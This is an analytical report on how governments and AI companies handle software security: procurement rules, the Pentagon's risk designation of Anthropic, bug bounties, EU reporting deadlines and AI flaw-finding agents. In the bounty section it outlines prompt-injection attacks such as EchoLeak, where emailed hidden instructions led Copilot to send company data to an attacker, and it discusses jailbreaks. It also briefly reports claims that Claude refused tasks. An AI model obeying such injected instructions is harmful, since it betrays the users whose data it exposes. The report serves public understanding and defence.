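OMB dropped the form as a general requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) told agencies that no single method of assuring security suits them all and that each agency head is responsible for their agency's network. The memo called the old process "unproven and burdensome", according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*, and faulted it for ignoring insecure hardware.

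Agencies can still require suppliers to complete the attestation form but no longer have to, as Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) explained. Agencies must keep inventories of their software and hardware and write their own policies for judging both. They may also ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicted that the change would leave sellers less certain about what agencies want.

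Vought's complaint that the form was unproven is fair. A signature is evidence that an executive was willing to accept legal risk, but it is little evidence about the code. Biden tried to solve that problem in his January 2025 order by adding evidence and checks, which agencies must now devise themselves. That is hard for a small agency buying from Microsoft or Google. SC Media's *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* recommended that buyers use CISA's software acquisition guide instead.

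### The Secure by Design pledge

CISA launched the *Secure by Design Pledge*, a voluntary pledge for makers of business software, in May 2024. Signers promise to make a good-faith effort over one year towards seven goals.

| Goal | What signers work towards |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | More customers proving their identity with something besides a password |
| Default passwords | Fewer products that ship with the same password in every copy |
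| Classes of vulnerability | Preventing at least one common type of flaw across the company's products |
| Security patches | More customers installing them |
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | A public policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws without legal threats |
| CVE records | Prompt, accurate public records of serious flaws that customers must patch or attackers are exploiting |
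| Evidence of intrusions | Logs and other records that help customers detect and investigate a break-in |

The disclosure goal is the most specific, since a company either has a disclosure policy or doesn't. Most of the other goals leave companies wide discretion. A signer can start with a few products, choose which type of flaw to work on and show progress with a blog post. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA's cyber resilience program* reported at the launch that it was unclear whether signers could also choose among the goals, and that CISA would have little recourse if they did.

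Google and Microsoft signed, as Poremba (2024) reported. OpenAI was not among the companies that launched the pledge.

Both signers have since made changes that match some of the goals. Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would publish CVE records for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install, and Google Cloud made the same promise that November. This goes beyond the pledge, which requires a record only if customers must act or attackers are already using the flaw. Google Cloud also said it would make multi-factor authentication compulsory for its users during 2025. Microsoft's free logs fit another of the goals, but the company agreed to provide them after the 2023 email theft, before the pledge existed. The pledge may have sped up some of this work, but the companies had other reasons to do it.

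CISA says on its pledge page that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence to the pledge". In January 2026 it was still inviting companies to sign there and linking to their progress reports, but it has archived its 2024 launch announcement, and the officials who led the initiative left the agency in 2025. There is little sign that anyone in government is pressing signers on what they promised.

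### Microsoft's engineers in China

In July 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, supervised them. The engineers worked out what needed doing, and the escorts carried out their instructions on the department's systems.

ProPublica reported that only US citizens with clearances may access the Pentagon's most sensitive data, and that since 2011 companies selling cloud services to the government have had to explain how they would screen staff who work with federal data. Microsoft devised the escort system to satisfy Pentagon officials who were worried about its foreign workforce. It did so on paper, because the escorts who had access and acted on the engineers' instructions were cleared Americans. But many escorts lacked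 the skill to judge those instructions and could miss a malicious command. Some were former military personnel with little coding experience.

China was a particular concern because its laws give officials broad powers to collect data, and experts told ProPublica that Chinese citizens and companies can hardly refuse a direct request from the security services. ProPublica showed that the arrangement was risky, but not that anyone had used it to steal data or plant code.

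Microsoft repeatedly said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. But ProPublica obtained a security plan that the company had submitted to the Defense Department in 2025 and found no mention of foreign engineers or of Microsoft's operations in China. The plan may have described the escorts accurately, but a reviewer could not have learned from it where the engineers were. Microsoft declined to comment on the omissions. Pentagon officials under three presidents had failed to notice the arrangement.

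Microsoft announced within days of the first report that it had stopped using China-based engineers for the department. It would not tell ProPublica whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over or whether it would keep using escorts. It confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, which serves civilian agencies.

In a July 2025 post quoted by ProPublica, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems. He ordered a review and later announced an audit. In September, according to ProPublica, the Pentagon banned cloud suppliers from using China-based staff on its systems and required them to keep records of any maintenance by foreign engineers. The record-keeping rule implies that some foreign engineers will continue to do this work, so it falls well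 short of Hegseth's demand. It does fix part of the original problem, because an auditor can now look for records of who did what.

### Anthropic and the supply chain label

In March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This designation allows the department to exclude a supplier from its own purchases and from the work its contractors do for it. Congress first created this power in 2010 because it was concerned that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack.

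Before the dispute, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trustworthy supplier. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

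On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the label implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and a ban on military contractors doing any business with the company.

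The Pentagon says it cannot depend on a supplier that might interfere with its work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, argued in a memo that an AI model is a "black box" whose maker could hide flaws in it or change its behaviour during a war. He also claimed that Anthropic wanted to approve military operations and had become hostile in the press.

Anthropic says that Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, that existing law did not anticipate AI surveillance, and that the government punished it for making these arguments in public. The company cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the department and its contractors test each new version before use. The government eventually dropped its claim about interference with installed models and relied instead on the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future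 version.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in that case covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Lin held that this refers to covert attacks, not an open dispute over contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair process and skipped steps required by law, including seriously considering milder measures.

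The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 law at issue also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that manipulation does not require malice. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and thought it reasonable to fear that the company might add more. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) noted that the majority also found no causal link between the label and Anthropic's public statements, and attributed the label to the failed contract talks. The law firm considered this inconsistent with Lin's findings.

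The label therefore remains in force under the 2018 law. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Contractors may have to identify and report where they use Anthropic's products. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought this one likely to succeed because the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

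The Pentagon may have used a security label for some other purpose, but it had at least one genuine operational concern, since a model that refuses an order during a battle could cost lives. The appeals court cited past refusals by Claude. The documented example came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve it. The Pentagon could have protected itself by buying from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The government replied in court that switching suppliers would not keep Anthropic out of its contractors' products. This is a sensible argument for some kind of exclusion, but Michael's memo had not mentioned it.

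The evidence that the designation had another purpose is stronger. Michael wrote his risk assessment on the first business day after Hegseth announced the result, although the Pentagon's regulations assigned that job to its intelligence under secretary. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. The government later conceded that no law had allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in the record that the Pentagon had worried about Anthropic as a supply chain risk before the dispute became public.

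Even on the appeals court's more favourable view, the label resulted from a failed negotiation over permitted uses. Nobody had found a vulnerability in Claude or a break-in at Anthropic. Michael gave much the same explanation on television on 20 November, attributing the label to terms of service that rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description is broader than the two restrictions recorded in the California case. It seems likely that the Pentagon used the label mainly to win an argument about who decides how the military uses AI, and to make an example of a company that had argued back.

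This could make security conditions less useful for security. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without findings or process. If suppliers see a risk label as a penalty for disagreeing, they have a reason to tell the government less about their products' limits, and buyers will learn less from the label.

### Whether the government can walk away

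The government's leverage as a buyer depends on whether it can switch suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and a government lawyer said it intended to finish removing Claude by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. Leaving Microsoft would be far harder, because agencies would have to replace much of their email, document, login and security software at once and retrain their staff.

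Andrew Grotto, a former White House director of cyber policy, argued in 2024 that this dependence leaves the government with little leverage over Microsoft's security, and that officials should encourage competition. Other critics have pointed to Microsoft's 2021 offer of free security upgrades, which agencies later had to pay to keep. Microsoft replied that its only goal had been to respond to an urgent White House request to protect agencies from foreign hackers. That may well be true, but the upgrades also made it harder for the agencies that adopted them to switch to another supplier.

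The escort case fits Grotto's argument fairly well. Microsoft had left important facts out of a security plan for some of the country's most sensitive systems, and it kept the government's business. Government pressure did get the China-based engineers removed within days, because Microsoft could meet that demand cheaply. A demand for slower product releases or an expensive redesign would test the government's leverage much better, and in that case a threat to switch suppliers would have little effect.

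The government has also found Anthropic harder to give up than Hegseth suggested. The military kept using Claude in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed. In April, as the appeals court refused to suspend the label, White House officials met Anthropic to discuss working together on Mythos, its model for finding software vulnerabilities. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Mythos that month.

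## How outsiders report flaws to the companies

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each pay outsiders who report serious flaws in their products. They handle ordinary software flaws similarly, but differ in how they handle flaws in AI models' behaviour and in which repaired flaws they make public.

### One report from start to finish

Suppose a researcher finds that opening a malicious project in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, lets an attacker run commands on the user's computer. The researcher reports the flaw through Bugcrowd, the company that runs OpenAI's bounty programme. A good report lists the steps to reproduce the flaw and includes a proof of concept, a small working attack that shows the flaw is real.

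Under its CVE assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. Security staff then triage it, checking that the flaw exists and deciding how urgent it is. Severity depends mainly on what an attacker could gain and how much help the attacker needs from the victim. A flaw that lets an attacker take over a computer is among the most serious, but its rating would be somewhat lower if the attacker had to trick someone into opening a project.

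Engineers then write and release a patch. OpenAI asks the researcher to keep the details private until it has a fix or an adequate workaround, and then agrees a publication date with them. The policy sets no deadline for the fix. A researcher who publishes early risks losing the reward and any legal protection that depends on following the rules.

Because Codex runs on users' own machines, the flaw would probably get a CVE identifier. OpenAI often reserves the number while engineers are working on the patch, and keeps it private until disclosure. Users and their security scanners can then look up which versions are unsafe. OpenAI credits the researcher on request. The bounty rules determine payment separately, so a report can lead to a CVE identifier without earning any money.

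### Who assigns CVE identifiers

The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs the CVE programme with money from CISA, which extended MITRE's contract in April 2025, hours before it was due to expire. Several hundred organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, can assign CVE identifiers themselves. Each company therefore makes the first decision on whether a flaw in its own product gets a public record. This is efficient because the company knows the product best, but the company also has a reason to keep the number of recorded flaws low.

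OpenAI generally assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. It also doesn't assign them to misconfigurations or to fixes that only add an extra layer of defence. Most of ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so the identifiers miss most of what can go wrong with the company's main product.

Microsoft has assigned identifiers more broadly. In June 2025 it gave one to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security had reported. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could read the email and send company data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers, so customers had nothing to install. They may still want a record, because they need to know whether their data was at risk before the fix. Under OpenAI's policy, a similar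 flaw in ChatGPT would probably get no identifier.

### Scope and rewards

The table compares the companies' programmes for AI products. For OpenAI it also includes the general security bounty, which covers the company's infrastructure.

| Company | Scope | Main exclusions | Maximum reward | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security flaws in products and infrastructure; some AI abuse risks in a separate programme | Jailbreaks, except in private programmes | $100,000 for security from March 2025, with critical rewards due to rise; $7,500 for abuse risks | Safe harbour for research that follows the rules |
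| Google | Security flaws and some kinds of abuse in AI products | Jailbreaks, false answers and other content problems | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Testing must be lawful and leave other people's data alone |
| Microsoft | Security flaws in Copilot and in AI features of business software | Prompt attacks that affect only the attacker; wrong or offensive answers | $30,000 at 2025 rates | Safe harbour for research within the programme's terms |

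OpenAI launched its bug bounty with rewards of $200 to $20,000 (OpenAI, 2023). By March 2025 it had rewarded 209 submissions, about two a week, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. That month it raised the maximum to $100,000 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings" (OpenAI, *Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). It also offered temporary bonuses for certain kinds of flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*.

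In March 2026, OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse risks that don't count as ordinary security vulnerabilities. Examples include tricking an agent into a harmful action and evading the controls that keep banned users out. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The two bounty teams can pass reports to each other, so a researcher's payment may depend heavily on which team handles the report.

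In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would raise its rewards again, paying more than four times as much for critical findings, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* noted that the announcement gave no exact amounts. If the increase applies to the maximum reward, the new maximum would be above $400,000.

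Google has paid bounties since 2010 and spends far more on them. In *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, it reported paying more than 700 researchers a total of over $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024. These totals cover all its programmes, including those for Android and the Chrome browser.

AI accounts for a small part of that money. Google reported paying over $400,000 at an invitation-only AI event in Tokyo in April 2025. If both figures cover the same kinds of flaw, that was nearly all of the roughly $430,000 it had paid for AI flaws by October, and ordinary submissions had earned very little in two years. Payments at the Tokyo event averaged less than $6,000 for each of just over 70 reports. A cloud event in June drew 130 reports and paid $1.6 million, or about $12,000 each.

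Microsoft runs a similar event, Zero Day Quest, at which invited researchers look for cloud and AI flaws alongside its engineers. In 2025 Microsoft paid $1.6 million for more than 600 submissions to the contest and its qualifying round. At the 2026 event, which had a $5 million prize pool, researchers found more than 80 high-impact flaws, SecurityWeek reported. Such an event can shorten triage, because researchers can demonstrate attacks to the people who will fix the flaws, but it can't replace a standing programme, since flaws turn up all year.

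### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection hides instructions in content a model reads, such as an email or web page. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions, for example by getting it to explain how to make a weapon. The companies pay for reports of many prompt injections but exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties.

The main reason is that the two attacks have different victims. In a prompt injection, an attacker turns someone else's AI system against that person. This resembles an ordinary security flaw, because the attacker gets access that belongs to another user. In a jailbreak, the person typing the prompt gets an answer the company did not want to give, without breaking into anyone else's account.

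Google's rules follow this distinction. According to *Google*, an article on the German technology site heise, qualifying attacks include prompt injections that the victim cannot see and that change something in their account. In one example, an attacker uses a manipulated calendar entry to open someone's smart shutters and switch their lights on or off. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as more serious if it works without a click from the victim, as EchoLeak did.

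OpenAI (2026) requires that a prompt injection reported to its Safety Bug Bounty work at least 50% of the time. AI models can respond differently to the same input, so triage staff need some way to tell a reliable attack from one that worked by chance. But 50% is a high threshold for measuring danger, since an attacker who sends 1,000 emails with a 5% success rate would still expect about 50 victims.

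Jailbreaks are also hard to fix one at a time. A programmer can often close a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but blocking one jailbreak may leave many rewordings that still work. A lasting repair may require more training or a separate filter. Triage staff would also have to judge whether each answer was harmful, and OpenAI points out that some jailbreaks only produce rude language or information anyone can find with a search engine.

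However, companies do pay for jailbreaks they consider serious enough. In 2024, Anthropic (2024) offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that reliably defeats a model's safeguards across many topics. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards to $50,000, more than six times the maximum in its public safety programme. Both companies admitted only researchers they had approved, which limits the number of reports and the number of people who see dangerous answers. The public exclusion therefore has more to do with the burden of handling reports than with the harm a jailbreak can do.

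Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argued that companies should accept reports of a much wider range of AI flaws, use a standard report form and protect researchers legally. They also wanted a shared system for passing reports between companies, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. The existing bounties do little to spread reports this way, since a researcher has to contact each company separately. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks, so its CVE process doesn't add them to a shared record either.

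The case for a shared system is strong for universal jailbreaks, which are few and serious. It is weaker for the many minor jailbreaks, because sharing them would also multiply the work of checking them.

### AI-written reports

AI has reduced the work of writing a report more than the work of checking one. Someone can ask a model to find a flaw in a product and submit the answer within minutes, but if the flaw doesn't exist, an engineer may spend hours trying to reproduce it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties in January 2026 because false AI-written reports were taking up too much of their time.

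Anthropic makes researchers do more of the checking. Its May 2026 bounty rules require a working proof of concept and allow the company to close theoretical or false reports from AI tools and automated scanners. This is fair to researchers who use AI carefully, because it tests the finding and not how they found it. In its security sprint, OpenAI could not reproduce most of its own agents' findings, which suggests that such a rule is necessary.

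Accurate AI-written reports can still duplicate one another, because many researchers running similar models on the same product will tend to find the same flaws. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw, and only once for several flaws with the same cause. In May it warned that it would probably close many reports about one weakness in Claude Code, its coding tool, as duplicates. The weakness let commands run without the user's permission, and Anthropic was already working on a broader repair.

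In 2026, Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through the bounty for its open-source software, according to SecurityWeek. It was also restructuring its rewards to favour complex memory-safety flaws, in which a program mishandles its memory in a way attackers can exploit. Together with OpenAI's larger rewards for critical findings, this suggests that companies want to pay more for difficult discoveries and less for flaws that an AI tool can find easily. That is sensible if researchers can still report the simpler flaws somewhere, since attackers can use the same tools to find them.

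### Anthropic's dispute with Cathedral

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its testing rules. Researchers want one because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in many countries, even with good intentions. In October 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral, a security startup only months old, showed how uncertain that protection can be.

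Cathedral, working under Anthropic's bug bounty, used AI agents to enter the company's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models. The Washington Post reported the break-in on 26 October after seeing a draft of Cathedral's report.

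Anthropic confirmed the access but disputed its importance. In *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Tangermann (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off the access the same day. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The systems Cathedral reached contained some customers' contact details and basic account records, but no conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

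Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty rules, failing to disclose everything it had done and exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the minimum, in line with good research practice. It argued that if weaknesses in ordinary business software could expose such an advanced company, every American company should take notice.

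Outsiders can check parts of both accounts against the published rules, starting with whether Cathedral was allowed to attack those systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes systems that another company owns, operates or controls, even if they have an Anthropic web address. Nobody has publicly named the software involved, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agents attacked a supplier's servers or a supplier's program running on Anthropic's own. The exclusion is reasonable because Anthropic cannot authorise an attack on another company's computers. But a real intruder would ignore it, and a programme that excludes suppliers will miss some of the easiest ways in. Microsoft has at least expanded its bounty to cover some third-party code.

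Anthropic has a stronger argument about the data. Its rules limit researchers to what is needed to prove that a flaw exists, and forbid them to read communications deliberately. If Cathedral's staff or agents deliberately opened even a few Slack messages, they broke that rule. The rules make no exception for researchers who want more convincing evidence of the danger. Cathedral could reasonably say that a list of accessible files would not have convinced anyone, but it could have asked Anthropic for permission before going further.

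The rules also require researchers to report any data they access and to get written confirmation from Anthropic before telling anyone else about a flaw. Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic and the software suppliers earlier in October. The report then circulated in the Trump administration and reached the Post. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic had agreed to this, or exactly what it thinks Cathedral left out.

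Whatever rules Cathedral broke, the break-in exposed a significant problem, according to Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the report for the Post. He said that third-party software is a difficult risk for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

Both sides had commercial reasons to present the affair as they did. Cathedral sells security tools to government and business, and a senior official told the Post that three federal agencies had recently hired it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

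Under Anthropic's policy, Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith and so qualifies for the safe harbour, even when the researcher's report embarrasses the company. Longpre and colleagues criticised this kind of clause in 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Letting an independent referee decide would make the promise more dependable, but no safe harbour from Anthropic could stop a software supplier from suing or a prosecutor from bringing charges. The US Justice Department has told its prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security research, but it can change that policy.

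Eight days after the Post's report, OpenAI announced its own partnership with Cathedral, whose researchers would look for weaknesses and check repairs. OpenAI had already announced in 2025 that the security firm SpecterOps was running simulated attacks on its office systems, cloud and products.

A contract with a paid tester avoids much of the uncertainty in a safe harbour, because the client can specify the systems, methods and data in advance. It could also allow tests of suppliers' software if the suppliers agree. But a paid tester has a reason not to embarrass its client, and the client usually controls publication. OpenAI probably gains more from using both contracts and bounties than from either alone, since bounty hunters may look in places that nobody thought to include in a contract.

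### The EU's reporting deadlines

Under bounty programmes, companies decide what to tell the public and when. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act limits that choice by requiring them to report actively exploited flaws. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence* that, two weeks before this duty began, the four companies had signed a letter urging businesses to fix weaknesses in their software.

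The duty covers hardware and software, including products that manufacturers released before it began. Manufacturers report through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team, usually in the EU country where the manufacturer makes its main decisions about product security. For OpenAI, Google and Microsoft this is probably Ireland, where all three have their European headquarters.

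The manufacturer's deadline starts only once it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. A bounty report from a researcher testing in good faith does not normally meet that condition. If the researcher also finds signs that criminals have already exploited the flaw, the manufacturer has to act quickly.

The table follows an invented flaw in a desktop AI assistant.

| Time | What happens | What the manufacturer must do |
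|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March 2027, 09:00 | Security staff learn that criminals are using the flaw to steal files | Start preparing the early warning and tell affected users |
| Tuesday 2 March, 09:00 | 24 hours have passed | Have sent an early warning, listing the EU countries where it knows the product is available |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | 72 hours have passed | Have described the product, the flaw, the attack and any protective steps |
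| Tuesday 9 March | The patch is ready | Release it to users |
| Tuesday 23 March | 14 days have passed since the patch | Have sent a final report on the flaw's severity, its impact and the repair |

The deadline for the final report depends on when a patch or workaround becomes available, so a slow repair postpones it. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as an intruder tampering with its update system. The first two deadlines are the same for these incidents, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

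Collecting reports of unpatched flaws in one place creates a risk that hackers or intelligence agencies will get hold of them, as security experts warned in 2023 while the EU was still negotiating the law. Lawmakers responded by allowing the national team to delay passing on a sensitive report. The first warning about a flaw also contains little technical detail, which limits what a thief could learn from it.

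The Act's fines for missing these duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The penalty provisions apply only from December 2027, so companies face less pressure to comply during the first 15 months of the legal duty to report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, building on ENISA's platform. The proposal kept the Act's 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines.

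The Act only partly covers hosted AI services. It applies to products, including any remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs to work. ChatGPT's desktop app is therefore a product, and the OpenAI servers behind it probably count as part of it. A chatbot available only through a website probably falls outside the Act. Whether a company must report a server flaw could therefore depend on whether it also offers an app.

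A separate EU directive, NIS2, requires cloud providers and many other important organisations to report significant incidents. It deals with disruption to services rather than flaws in products. Three member states were two years late putting it into national law, according to Constantin.

### How the United States differs

The United States has no general law that makes software manufacturers report exploited flaws to the government within a day. CISA publishes a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used and orders civilian federal agencies to fix them by set dates, but these deadlines do not bind the companies that wrote the software. If Microsoft learned of an attack on Windows, it would have to warn the authorities in the EU, while its duties in the United States would depend on its contracts and on who was affected.

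In the United States, publicly traded companies, such as Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. A 2022 law calls for operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but CISA postponed the final rule to 2026. California's requirement to report certain dangerous AI behaviour does not cover ordinary software flaws.

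The European system gives authorities a better chance to warn other users before an attack spreads. It also takes up security staff's time when they are busiest, though a short first warning should not delay a patch much. The American catalogue is more useful to the public because anyone can read it, but it depends on CISA learning about an attack.

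## How the companies report flaws in other people's software

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also report flaws they find in other people's software. Much of this software is open source, meaning anyone may read, use and change the code, and volunteers maintain a lot of it. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but somebody still has to check each one, write a patch and get it to users.

### How AI agents find and fix flaws

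Google DeepMind and Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days, built an agent called Big Sleep. It gives a language model the tools a human researcher would use to browse source code, run short scripts, and see what a program is doing through a debugger. In early experiments, the researchers also gave it a recent change to the code and asked it to look for similar mistakes. The agent forms a theory about how the program could fail, writes an input that should cause the failure, and runs the program on that input. A crash of the predicted kind confirms the flaw. When Google announced Big Sleep's first batch of 20 flaws in August 2025, a human expert still checked each report before Google sent it.

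Big Sleep's best-known find is CVE-2025-6965, a flaw in SQLite, a small database program inside most phones and web browsers. A query that asked for too many totals at once could corrupt SQLite's memory. Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *A summer of security* that only attackers had known about the flaw, and that Google's threat analysts had information suggesting they might use it. Big Sleep then found it in time for a patch. Walker believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw.

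Outsiders can confirm the flaw and the patch, but they must rely on Google's account of how close an attack was. Because the analysts' information narrowed the search, the case is good evidence that Big Sleep can find a flaw when people know roughly where to look, but weaker evidence that it would have found this one unaided.

OpenAI's agent was called Aardvark until March 2026, when the company renamed it Codex Security and offered it to paying customers. It first reads a project's code and writes a threat model, a description of what the system does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. The project's developers can correct this description. The agent then searches for flaws and ranks them by the harm they could do in that system. Where possible, it tries to trigger each flaw in a sandbox. It then proposes a patch for the developers to review.

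OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reported that Codex Security had scanned more than 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and found 792 critical flaws and 10,561 of high severity. These flaws were in the projects of customers testing the product, and OpenAI did not say how many the customers had confirmed or fixed. Its findings in widely used open-source software are fewer but easier to check, and had led to 14 CVE identifiers, including several for GnuTLS, a library that programs use to encrypt connections. OpenAI also reported that false positives had fallen by more than half during testing, but it did not give the starting rate, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

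Google's CodeMender focuses on repairing flaws. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a program that crashed because it wrote past the end of a block of memory. CodeMender used a debugger and a code search tool to trace the crash to a mistake elsewhere, in how the program kept track of nested elements while reading an XML file. A patch at the point of the crash might have stopped that crash but left the mistake in place.

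CodeMender then checks the patch. It can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results, or feed the program large numbers of odd inputs to see if it breaks. It also uses solvers, which work out mathematically whether a dangerous condition can occur. A second AI model compares the code before and after the patch, and CodeMender revises it if the model finds unintended changes. As of October 2025, human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

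The agent also rewrites code that nobody has reported as broken. In libwebp, an image compression library, it added annotations that make the compiler insert checks on memory limits. Attackers had used a libwebp flaw to break into iPhones in 2023, and Popa and Flynn wrote that these checks would have made that flaw impossible to exploit. In the six months to October 2025, open-source projects accepted 72 security fixes from CodeMender. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026), in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, reported that Google was using both agents on its own systems, including the Chrome browser, but gave no new total for accepted fixes.

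### More findings than repairs

Anthropic has published much more detailed figures than OpenAI or Google, and its figures suggest that repairs are falling far behind discoveries. By 2 November 2026, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, according to Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629.

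*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched as of May. Over the next five months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled to nearly 4,500. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are false alarms and maintainers will have decided that others don't need fixing, but it is very unlikely that the backlog was shrinking.

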